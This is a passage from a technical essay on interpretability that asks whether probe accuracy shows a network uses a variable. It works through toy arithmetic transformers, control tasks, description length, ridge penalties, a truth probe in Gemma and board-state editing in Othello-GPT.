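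According to Lepori and colleagues, the method's main limitation is that it requires a complete causal graph, which nobody can write for language modelling as a whole. Researchers can still use the method on a narrow task where they can predict how one variable should affect the output.

### Swaps that work through a dormant direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a successful swap may not have found a variable the network uses. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x from input to output through three hidden units:

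h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The third unit carries x to the output. The first unit also holds x but has no effect on the output, so its direction is called disconnected. The second unit could affect the output but is always 0, so its direction is called dormant.

Take x = 1 for the base and x = 5 for the source. Swapping only the first unit gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Swapping only the second changes nothing, because it is 0 for both inputs. But swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives

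h = (3, 2, 1), with output 2·2 + 1 = 5

The output is what we would expect if the swap had changed x to 5, but the third unit's value is still 1. The disconnected unit's value differed between the inputs, and the swap carried that difference into the dormant unit.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model reads that Mary and John went to a shop and that John then gave something to someone, and has to fill in the missing name, "Mary". Earlier work suggested that the order of the two names matters but the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Distributed alignment search nevertheless found a direction in that MLP that seemed to carry the order. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. Figures above 100% mean the preference reversed on average.

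| What the swap replaced | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, swapping along the direction loses most of its effect when the researchers remove the part that the MLP's output weights map to zero. Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the model's original preference. In the residual stream, all three swaps have similar effects. The researchers could also find an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding one is little evidence of what the MLP had learned.

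Wu, Geiger and colleagues published a reply in 2024, and the disagreement is partly about when an explanation counts as an illusion. Makelov and colleagues themselves raise an objection to the small example. If we rotate the coordinates of the hidden layer, the "illusory" direction becomes the one that carries x, and the other two become a new disconnected and dormant pair. The choice of coordinates within a single layer therefore decides which direction looks genuine. They reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as the MLP and the residual stream, so the distinction is less arbitrary there.

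This objection is weaker for the arithmetic networks. In GPT-2, information about the names can bypass the MLP through the residual stream, but in the one-layer networks, all information about a and b reaches P through the attention block, so no copy of a² can bypass a swap made just after that block. The search also failed to produce a + b or a − b in the a² − b² network, which suggests that it can't easily create whatever variable the researcher asks for.

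### Nonlinear swaps can make b² look used

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the restriction to rotations is essential. They replace the rotation with an arbitrary invertible function, called an alignment map, and prove that under certain assumptions such a map can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input, that for any given output each layer has some activation vector that produces it, and that the network has enough neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

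The a² + b network gives a simple illustration, though not one from their paper. Suppose the vector at P determines a and b. Leaving aside b = 0, a nonlinear map could re-express that vector as three coordinates: a, the square of b and the sign of b. Swapping the square and mapping back gives exactly the vector for a different value of b. In the example above, the vector for b = 50 becomes the vector for b = 20, and the network outputs 81, as the graph predicts. The method would score nearly 100% on b², even though the network only uses b itself.

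A test for use therefore needs some limit on how an intervention may change a variable. This intervention changes b² only by replacing b. Under a wave code, a rotation can't do the same for every pair of inputs, because the sines of the new number generally differ from those of the base and the source. But searching for rotations assumes that the network stores its variables in linear subspaces, so the search may miss a variable that the network computes in a nonlinear format.

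Sutter and colleagues show that the problem also arises with maps learned from data. They used invertible neural networks as alignment maps for language models on the same kind of sentence about two people. Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% for models with random weights, which can't do the task. When they followed one model through training, a sufficiently complex map scored nearly perfectly from the start, while rotations' scores rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues take this as intuitive support for rotations but say they can't justify the preference formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may partly learn the task.

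They advise using linear maps when there is independent reason to think the variable is stored linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, much as they do with probes. Testing on new values also helps. The learned nonlinear map had low accuracy when the names in the test sentences differed from those in training. The arithmetic experiments held out pairs of numbers instead of individual numbers, so a flexible map could have passed by memorising how to handle each value of b.

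## Which controls make probe accuracy better evidence?

A probe's accuracy is easier to interpret when compared with its accuracy in a case where success would mean little. Since 2019, researchers have proposed several such comparisons, mostly for language models. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, points out that they address different problems, so passing one control doesn't make up for skipping another. Most of them measure how much of the computation the probe itself does. The a² + b network shows that this is a very different question from whether the network uses the variable.

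### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a probe might use the activations only to recognise a word and then recall the label it had learned for that word. Their control task gives each distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. In the part-of-speech version, the label is one of 45 tags, with common tags chosen more often, so "dog" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising the word and remembering its label. Hewitt and Liang subtract the accuracy on random labels from the accuracy on real ones and call the difference selectivity (*control-task selectivity*, in full).

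They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks. The table gives results for ELMo's first layer above the word embeddings.

| Probe | Real tags | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

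The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so most of the gain comes from memorization. Cutting the layer to ten units barely lowers accuracy on the real task. Dropout, a popular remedy that switches off random parts of the probe during training, left the larger probe's selectivity at 4.1. On a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, the probe with a large hidden layer was slightly more accurate on the control (93.0%) than on the real labels (92.3%).

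Hewitt and Liang's control-task selectivity compares one probe's accuracy on real and random labels, while Lepori and colleagues compare the selectivity of linear probing and circuit probing on b², a variable the network doesn't use. Because b² is a systematic function of an input, a probe could read it far better than random labels even in a network that never uses it.

### What random labels would show in the a² + b network

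A fair control for b² would pair the 113 numbers at random, with one left over, so that the random labels form 57 classes, as the squares do. If the vectors for the 113 numbers are close to linearly independent, a linear probe should score near 100% on the random labels too. Selectivity would then be near zero, so 100% accuracy on b² would mean little. The linear probe on ELMo may have been unable to memorise more of the labels because ELMo's vectors have 1,024 entries for a vocabulary of many thousands of words, whereas the vectors here have 128 entries for 113 numbers.

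But the same warning would apply to a², which the network does use, as long as the vector at P still encodes the identity of a. If the network stores numbers as sines and cosines, a probe should read squares more easily than random pairings, and both a² and b² would then pass the control. In either case, the control would not distinguish the variable the network uses from the one it doesn't.

There is also a dispute about what a high score on random labels means. Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe itself can learn them. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running the control on GPT-2 Small and on a copy with random weights. Besides two ordinary probes they used a method based on prompting, which keeps the model frozen, trains 200 vectors to place in front of the sentence, and takes the tag from the model's own prediction of the next token. These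 are the accuracies on random labels:

| Method | Trained GPT-2 | Random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 48.75% | 35.76% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 69.58% | 45.71% |
| Prompting | 74.48% | 7.66% |

GPT-2 can't have learned these labels in training, because the researchers made them up afterwards. Yet all three methods learn them much better from the trained model, probably because its activations keep words distinct in a form that is easy to use. So low selectivity may come from a network that preserves word identity well rather than from an overly powerful probe.

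The choice of control can reverse a ranking. Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, 19.80 points against 40.81 for the linear probe. But judged by accuracy on the real tags in the random model, prompting learns the least on its own. It scores 13.14%, barely above the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag, while the linear probe scores 38.84%.

Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers fits this objection better than their description of the control does. The same kind of linear probe scored 71.2% on random labels in the first layer and 65.2% in the second. They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which might also explain that layer's small lead on real tags. In the a² + b network, the vector at P has to carry the identity of b for the network to answer, so a high score on random labels of b would partly reflect that requirement.

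### Description length

Two probes can reach similar accuracies with very different amounts of effort. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort in bits. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them as cheaply as possible. The sender transmits a small first block without any model. Both sides train the same probe on it, and the sender uses that probe's probabilities to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With K possible labels and a first block of t₁ examples, the total cost is

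L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A label that the probe predicts with probability 0.5 costs one bit, and one that it predicts with probability 0.99 costs about 0.014 bits. A rule that the probe can pick up from a few examples therefore gives a short code. In a second version, the sender transmits the probe's weights along with the labels, and the cost includes both.

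On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random labels. The description length was 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random labels when the code included the probe's weights, and 96 and 515 when the labels were encoded block by block. On the word embeddings below that layer, the probe was less accurate on real tags (93.7%) than on random labels (96.3%), but the real tags still had the shorter code (163 kilobits against 267). Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random labels for eight of them, but the description length was not shorter for the random labels with any of the ten.

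We can estimate the method's result for b² by assuming an idealised probe that memorises a number's label from one example. For a random pairing, each of the 113 numbers takes log₂ 57 = 5.8 bits at its first appearance and almost none later, or about 660 bits in all. If the activations contain cosines and the probe finds them, it needs only one number from each pair, which halves the total to about 330 bits. A code of about 330 bits would be good evidence that the activations group b with −b, but it wouldn't show that the network uses the grouping. The code for a² would be equally short if the network stores a in the same way.

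### Untrained networks and unseen tokens

An untrained network is a natural baseline, but researchers construct it in different ways. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and put random matrices in the layers above. A probe for parts of speech scored 91.3% on the embeddings alone, 95.7% on the first random layer and 97.8% on the first trained one, so even random layers mix in some useful context. Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2, and the accuracy of their probe with hidden layers fell from 94.01% to 47.89% on a similar task. Keeping the trained embeddings isolates what the upper layers learned, while resetting everything also counts what the embeddings learned.

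Description length usually widened the difference between trained and random models. For parts of speech, the block-by-block code was 192 kilobits for the trained first layer and 294 for the random one. But for coreference, which means deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the version that includes the weights gave ELMo's trained second layer a slightly longer code than the random one (56.8 against 54.3), while the block-by-block version gave the trained layer the shorter code.

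In the a² + b network this baseline would probably cast doubt on both squares, because a linear probe could already read a² perfectly very early in training. That would be misleading for a². A network can come to use information that was readable before it learned anything, so the lack of any improvement over an untrained network isn't evidence against use. (Darade and Thorat also include an untrained baseline in their study of digits.)

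Researchers can also test a probe on words absent from its training data. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues note in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that the best solution to Hewitt and Liang's control is a lookup table that returns the training label for each word it has seen and the most common label for new words. This table fails on unseen words, so holding out whole words rules out memorisation without weakening the probe.

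For b², the equivalent is the test described earlier, which holds out one root of each square. Success would rule out a pure lookup table, but not a network that merely stores b as waves. Researchers can also test a regression probe on values of the variable that were absent from its training data. For example, they could train a probe for years on one range of years and test it on another.

### The case for stronger probes

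Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea that simple probes are better. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T and a representation R,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(T | R) is what remains once the representation is known. Because a probe's expected loss is an upper bound on H(T | R), the most accurate estimate comes from the probe with the lowest loss, however complex. On this view a weak probe simply underestimates what is there.

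Pimentel and colleagues also ask why a good probe should be bad at memorising, since knowing a language includes memorising much of its vocabulary. Hewitt and Liang had found that their probe with a hidden layer often mislabelled singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural, and they suspected that the probe was combining features by itself. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the linear probe makes more errors overall, so preferring it increases the risk of misjudging what the model has learned.

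Their own theory, however, makes the amount of information almost useless as evidence. If every sentence gives a different set of vectors, one can in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so we know without an experiment that the vectors carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Likewise, because the vector at P determines b, it carries full information about b² and about every random labelling of b.

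To get a more useful quantity, Pimentel and colleagues compare the representation with a reduced version of it, c(R), which might keep only the identity of the word:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

If c keeps only b, the gain for b² is zero, because b determines b². The gain for a + b is up to log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits, because b alone gives no information about the sum. The gain therefore distinguishes functions of one token from functions of two. It doesn't distinguish a² from b², because the gain for a² is also zero when c keeps only a. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that changing the labels, as Hewitt and Liang do, is equivalent to changing the representation, as Pimentel and colleagues do, provided the control is randomised.

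In practice, the gains were small when Pimentel and colleagues compared a multilingual version of BERT with word vectors that ignore context. For parts of speech, BERT gave the higher estimate in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical links between words, it gave the higher estimate in all eleven, but by at most 12%. Some of the estimates for parts of speech were negative, even though the true gain can't be negative. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the required functions from limited data. So even with strong probes, the estimates depended on how easy the information was to extract.

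Pimentel and colleagues concede that this ease is what many researchers care about, and that a simple probe may show whether information is in a form that later layers could use. For studying how a network computes, I find this the better argument. In the network with two tasks, the nonlinear probe, but not the linear one, read the variable that the current task doesn't use. Barez and colleagues recommend the least expressive probe that is sufficient, and ask researchers to report results across random seeds and data splits. Voita and Titov found that the random seed determined which of ELMo's two upper layers scored higher. Still, a linear probe is only a rough stand-in for the next block, which may be nonlinear and may not use what the probe reads.

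### Penalising large weights

Even among linear probes, the fitting method affects which direction the probe finds. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) compared two ways of fitting regression probes for continuous variables. Ordinary least squares minimises only the squared error, while ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights.

To see what the penalty does, shift the activations and the target so that each averages zero, and describe the activations by their principal components. These are perpendicular directions whose coordinates don't correlate across the data. The fitting problem then splits into a separate problem for each direction. Write z_j for input j's coordinate along one direction, f_j for its target and w for the probe's weight. The quantity to minimise is

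Σ_j (w z_j − f_j)² + λw²

Its derivative is zero when w(Σ z_j² + λ) = Σ z_j f_j. Dividing by the number of inputs n gives

w = cov / (variance + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between the coordinate and the target. Without a penalty, the weight is cov/variance, and a small variance can make it very large.

A direction that has nothing to do with the target will still show a small covariance in any finite sample. If the coordinate has standard deviation σ_v and the target σ_f, the chance covariance is typically about σ_v σ_f/√n. Dividing by the variance σ_v² leaves a weight of about σ_f/(σ_v √n), which grows as the direction gets quieter. Here is a made-up example with 8,000 inputs and a target with variance 1:

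| Direction | Variance | Covariance | Weight without penalty | Weight with λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the target | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Unrelated to it | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |

Without a penalty, the probe points mostly along the unrelated direction. Copying the activations' component along that direction from one input to another changes almost nothing, because the activations hardly vary along it.

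Emneby and colleagues tested this on two networks. One was a small transformer trained on Mess3, a random process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol, the network has to track the probability of each hidden state, and the probe reads those three probabilities. The other was Meta's language model Llama-2-7B, with a probe for the birth years of named people. In Llama, they copied the activations' component along the probe's direction from one person to another and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match the first person's. The errors below are mean squared errors, and the last column gives the angle between the probe's directions and those that distributed alignment search found by fitting to the outcomes of interventions.

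| Probe | Error in reading the variable | Error after intervention | Variance along the direction | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3, no penalty | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Mess3, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Llama-2-7B, no penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |

In both networks, the probe without a penalty read the variable more accurately than the penalised probe but was worse at controlling it. On Llama-2-7B, intervening with the unpenalised probe gave an error of 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The penalised probe roughly halved that error, so its control was still far from complete.

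Testing a probe on held-out data only sometimes reveals this failure. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the Llama data, the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, a clear warning. On Mess3, the unpenalised probe was still about ten times more accurate than the penalised probe on held-out data, yet steering with it had almost no effect. Chance covariance can't fully explain the Mess3 result, because the main dataset contains every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. Emneby and colleagues leave the source of the covariance open.

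High variance alone doesn't earn a direction a large weight under the penalty. When λ is very large, the weights become proportional to the covariance with the target, so a high-variance direction unrelated to the target still gets almost no weight. In Llama-2-7B, the best penalised probe gave little weight to the direction with the highest variance, which varied about 6,700 times as much as the probe's own direction.

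How Emneby and colleagues chose λ makes the result harder to count as evidence for probing. A probe's error on the data used to fit it rises steadily with λ, so choosing λ by accuracy on that data would mean using no penalty. They chose the λ with the lowest intervention error. Measuring that error is a causal test, and a researcher who can run it has better evidence that the network uses the variable than probe accuracy provides. Still, the probes came notably close to the directions from distributed alignment search. They were fitted without interventions, which were used only to choose from a short list of candidates.

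I doubt a penalty would help with b². A penalty removes directions the network doesn't use, but the probe for b² may rely on cosines the network needs to represent b. The result also covers only regression probes and one large language model, while the probe for b² is a classifier.

### How much a score should change our minds

A control is useful because it helps to estimate how likely a score would be if the network didn't use the variable. We can write the comparison as a likelihood ratio:

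ratio = P(score, if the variable is used) / P(score, if it is not used)

Multiplying the prior odds of "used" by this ratio gives the posterior odds. A ratio of 10 turns even odds into ten to one, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

In the a² + b network, a linear probe for a² would very probably score 100% if the network uses a², and also if it doesn't use a² but brings the identity of a to P in a readable form. The ratio of those two probabilities is close to 1. The same is true of b², so two perfect scores should not change our opinion of whether the network uses either variable. We had better reason to expect a² beforehand, but that reason comes from the task, not the probe.

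In the a² − b² network, the linear probe's scores help distinguish subtracting squares from multiplying a + b by a − b. Its perfect scores on the two squares contribute little, because both algorithms need a and b.

The linear probe's failures on a + b and a − b help us tell whether the network squares its inputs or multiplies a + b by a − b. If it squares them, we expect both failures, so their probability is about 1. If it multiplies, their probability is 1 − q, where q is the probability that a linear probe could read a + b or a − b at that point. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1/(1 − q). With q = 0.9, the evidence favours squaring by about ten to one. If we think the network may well compute a + b and a − b later, in the MLP, q could be 0.5, and the ratio would be only about 2.

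Circuit probing's 99% accuracy on a² in that network is stronger evidence because it is far above the identity baseline. How much stronger depends on how often circuit probing scores that high on a square the network doesn't use, and b² in the a² + b network is only one test of that. If a method produces no false positives in m independent tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false positive rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/m), which is 95% after one test and 14% after twenty.

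The arithmetic networks offer a cheap supply of further trials. Take the shifted square (b − c)² for any c from 1 to 112. It pairs up the 113 numbers just as b² does, and the network has no use for it. It should also be as easy to read as b² if the network stores b as waves of frequency w, because

cos(w(b − c)) = cos(wc)·cos(wb) + sin(wc)·sin(wb)

is a weighted sum of the cosine and sine of b. If a linear probe scores 100% on all the shifted squares of b, its 100% on b² needs no special explanation. (The shifted squares resemble each other too closely to count as 112 independent trials.)

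For a, probing for the shifted squares could give us new evidence. If the attention block passes on only a², the vector at P no longer distinguishes 20 from 93, which have the same square modulo 113. But (20 − 1)² is 22 modulo 113 and (93 − 1)² is 102, so a probe for (a − 1)² would be right only about half the time. A score of 100% on a² together with about 50% on (a − 1)² would be hard to explain unless the network had merged each a with −a before that point. That would be good evidence that the network computes a², though we would still need an intervention to show that it uses the result. If the probe reads (a − 1)² perfectly as well, a can still be recovered from the vector, and the score on a² is again uninformative.

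## Does decodability come apart from use in other networks?

In the a² + b network, b² depends on a single input, and the network needs that input anyway. The transformers that Darade and Thorat trained show that a decodable variable can also go unused when it depends on several inputs. Each network receives a number N, a base B and a position D, and has to output the digit at position D of N in base B, counting from zero on the right. The textbook formula is

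digit = ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B

where the brackets mean rounding down. For N = 200, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is 12.5, which rounds down to 12, so the digit is 12. For D = 0 the digit is 8, the remainder when 200 is divided by 16.

The formula suggests three intermediate variables: B^D, the quotient N/B^D and the rounded quotient. Three ten-layer networks, trained from different random starts, answered 99.83% of held-out questions correctly on average. Linear regression probes at the token for D predicted B^D with an R² of 1.00 and both quotients with an R² of 0.96. A regression on the plain numbers N, B and D reached an R² of only 0.25 for B^D and 0.50 for the quotients.

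### What the output reads from the token for D

To test whether the networks use these variables, Darade and Thorat changed what the output positions read from the token for D. They ran a network on one question (the source) and replaced only the keys and values that the D token supplies to the output positions with those from another question (the donor).

Suppose the source has N = 200, B = 16 and D = 1, so the answer is 12. A donor with N = 100 has a rounded quotient of 6. If the output takes the quotient from the token for D, the answer should change to 6. In the experiment, the answer never changed when the donor differed only in N or only in B, but it matched the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases when the donor differed only in D. The output therefore takes the value of D from this token and nothing that depends on N or B.

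Blocking attention to the token in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, although the quotients are still decodable in those layers. Blocking it in layers 1 to 9 reduced accuracy to 35.06%.

Darade and Thorat conclude only that the quotients are not what this one route carries to the output. The network might still divide N by B^D at the output positions, where they did not analyze the calculation. They also searched for a small set of attention connections that could do the task without the others. The circuits they found kept about a fifth of the candidate connections and still answered 93.40% of questions correctly. In these circuits, N, B and D reach the output mostly separately.

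### Why the quotients were easy to read

Even before training, when the weights were random, probes read the intermediate variables well, in some cases nearly as well as after training. For the quotients, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one. Even random attention mixes the tokens, and a random MLP applies nonlinear functions to the mixture, so a probe can use many combinations of the inputs.

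The small dataset probably also made B^D easier to decode. It contained only ten bases, which allow at most 58 combinations of B and D, and random cross-validation puts nearly all of these in both the training and test sets. Each activation vector has 384 entries, so once the network has mixed B and D, a probe for B^D could work as a lookup table that stores a value for each combination.

A high R² for the quotient doesn't require division either. In base 10, the quotients for a three-digit N are N, N/10, N/100 and N/1000 when D is 0, 1, 2 and 3. Nearly all of the variance comes from D = 0, where the quotient is N itself. A rule that uses only N and whether D is zero, giving N when D = 0 and 20 otherwise, would have an R² of about 0.99. (This calculation is not from the paper.)

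These results weaken the case that decoding a function of several tokens is better evidence than decoding a function of one. A high probe score shows that something has combined the tokens, but random weights can also combine them.

### Properties that cannot help with the task

Language researchers had encountered the same problem earlier. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, both main verbs in every pair were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help the networks answer. For comparison, they trained other networks on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs.

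They then trained a nonlinear probe to tell past from present tense, using different verbs for training and testing. Guessing gives 50%. These are the probe's accuracies for a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence:

| Word embeddings at the start | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained on past tense only |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on other text | 82.93% | 82.79% |
| Random | 63.75% | 63.07% |

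Removing any use for tense made almost no difference in either row, but using pretrained embeddings made a large difference. So most of what the probe found came from the task the embeddings were first trained on, rather than the task the researchers were studying.

The past-tense data may have contained some errors, since the automatic tense labels matched the benchmark's own labels only 89% of the time. A network also gains nothing by discarding information about a property that stays constant. A second experiment avoided this problem by letting the irrelevant property vary. The task was to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a c at random into half of the strings. Probes detected the c well above chance. They did worse on networks with fewer hidden units, which suggests that irrelevant information survives partly because the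 networks have spare capacity.

### A truth probe in a language model

A probe's direction can matter to a network even if most of the features aligned with it do not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google. The probe is one direction, w, in the activations at layer 20. The researchers instructed the model to answer deceptively, gave it factual statements, and compared its scores for the answers "True" and "False".

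To break the activations into smaller parts, they used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, only a few of which are active at once:

h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Each direction dᵢ is a feature, and fᵢ measures how active it is on the current input. The researchers ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features in two ways. The probe ranking used |w·dᵢ|, which measures how well a feature lines up with the probe. The behaviour ranking used the average size of the gradient, with respect to fᵢ, of the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, which is a small overlap, though more than the fewer than one expected by chance.

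The researchers then deleted features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activations and counted how often the answer flipped. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. On statements not used for the rankings, the gap was smaller: deleting shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, and deleting probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

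Despite the paper's title, the probe's direction w does have a causal effect, since removing all of it flipped 18.1% of answers. The weakness is in ranking features by their alignment with w, which ignores how active each feature is. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's output, deleting them flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 best-aligned features. Deleting the best-aligned features removed more of the activation vector than deleting 16 shared features but flipped fewer answers, so the size of the change doesn't in general explain such differences.

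It is less clear that the model uses truth. Deleting the shared features changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues take this consistency as a sign of causal control, but the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements beforehand, so most answers could only change in that direction. The deletion changed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones. Features that simply favour the word "True" could produce this pattern. A stricter test would instruct the model to deceive, make it treat a true statement as false, and check whether it then answers "True".

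### Causal effect without decodability

An activation can also affect a network's output even when a probe cannot decode the relevant variable from it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes on a grid. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An additional token, CLS, has no patch and gathers information for the final classification.

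The researchers ran the network on pairs of images and copied one token's activation from the first run into the second. Suppose the first image contains objects A and B, and the second only A. If A's token contained information only about A, copying its activation would change nothing. In the middle layers, copying it changed the network's count from 1 to 2, so A's token must have contained information about the rest of the image. Yet the total could be decoded only weakly from such tokens with linear probes.

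In the final layers the pattern reversed. Probes on object tokens exceeded 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens no longer affected the count. This may be partly because the classifier in a standard vision transformer reads only the CLS token, so whatever an object token holds after the last attention block cannot affect the answer. Probes on the CLS token passed 90% by the middle layers, but copying it changed the count only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that in the middle layers attention is still adding new information from the object tokens to CLS, which would make an earlier copy less important.

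The probes may have scored poorly in the middle layers because they overfitted, as they had only about 750 training images for vectors of 768 entries. However, the same amount of data was enough in the final layers. Another possible explanation is that each token holds only part of the count. In one test, the first image had a rectangle and two squares, and the second had only the rectangle. If the rectangle's token held the total, copying it from the first image to the second should have raised the count from 1 to 3, but the count rose to 2 and never to 3.

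The middle-layer tokens therefore have a causal effect, but this result is evidence that no single one of them carries the count as a variable the network uses. The network may add up contributions from several tokens. If so, a probe that reads one token at a time would miss most of the information. A probe on all the object tokens together would test this.

### Othello-GPT, where editing works

The best-known case of a probe finding something a network uses comes from the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without being given the board state. Nonlinear probes could recover the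 board state from its activations, but linear probes did poorly.

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda traced the linear probes' failure to their labels, which recorded each disc's colour. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let s be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The network encodes m = sc, which is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The disc's colour is therefore c = sm. Since s changes sign every turn, a probe that gives m a fixed weight will be right about the colour on one player's turns and wrong on the other's.

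Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", and reached 75% with "black", "white" and "empty". Always guessing a square's most common state at that point in the game gives 61.8%.

They then edited the board inside the network. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at every layer. If the edited board allows n legal moves, the network's n highest-ranked moves should now be exactly those. The researchers counted both the illegal moves on that list and the legal moves missing from it, and averaged over 1,000 test positions:

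| Edit | Errors without intervention | Errors after adding the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The Othello edit meets the strict standard for use, because the rules of Othello determine which moves it should make legal, and the network's predictions change to match. Counterfactual embeddings did not meet this standard in the a² − b² network. Gradient descent can't fully explain that failure, since the original Othello study also used it to edit activations and averaged only 0.12 errors after flipping a disc. How the variable is encoded may matter more, because changing an Othello square seems to require changing the activations along only one direction, while changing a variable encoded as waves would require coordinated changes to many sines and cosines.

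The result has held up in other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a model with four layers and one attention head responded to such edits much as the original did. In *MetaOthello* (2026), Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained new models on Othello and on games with altered rules. In models that had learned two games, probes trained on one game could edit the board of the other nearly as well as that game's own probes.

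The board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete correct board, so the network can't always derive the moves from the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler circuits also contribute late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Edits to late positions still worked, averaging 0.11 errors.

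### What differs between the cases

The table compares the cases in which the researchers intervened on the network.

| Decodable variable | What it depends on | Decodable before training? | Intervention | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² | One number | Very probably | Erasure, deletion, swaps | Harm from removing b² may come from damage to b |
| Quotient at the token for D | Three numbers | Largely | Swapping what the output reads | None from N or B |
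| Truth of a statement in Gemma | Several words | Not reported | Deleting a direction or features | Some answers flip |
| Count in final-layer object tokens | The whole image | Not reported | Swapping tokens | None |
| State of an Othello square | Many moves | Apparently not | Adding a direction | Moves change as the rules predict |

Whether a variable depends on a single input doesn't determine whether the network uses it. In Othello-GPT, a square's emptiness depends only on whether one particular move has been played, except for the four squares that start full. The probe's "empty" direction is close to the opposite of what the first attention layer writes when that move appears, so emptiness is easy to decode for much the same reason as b². But the network does use emptiness, since erasing a disc changes the predicted moves correctly.

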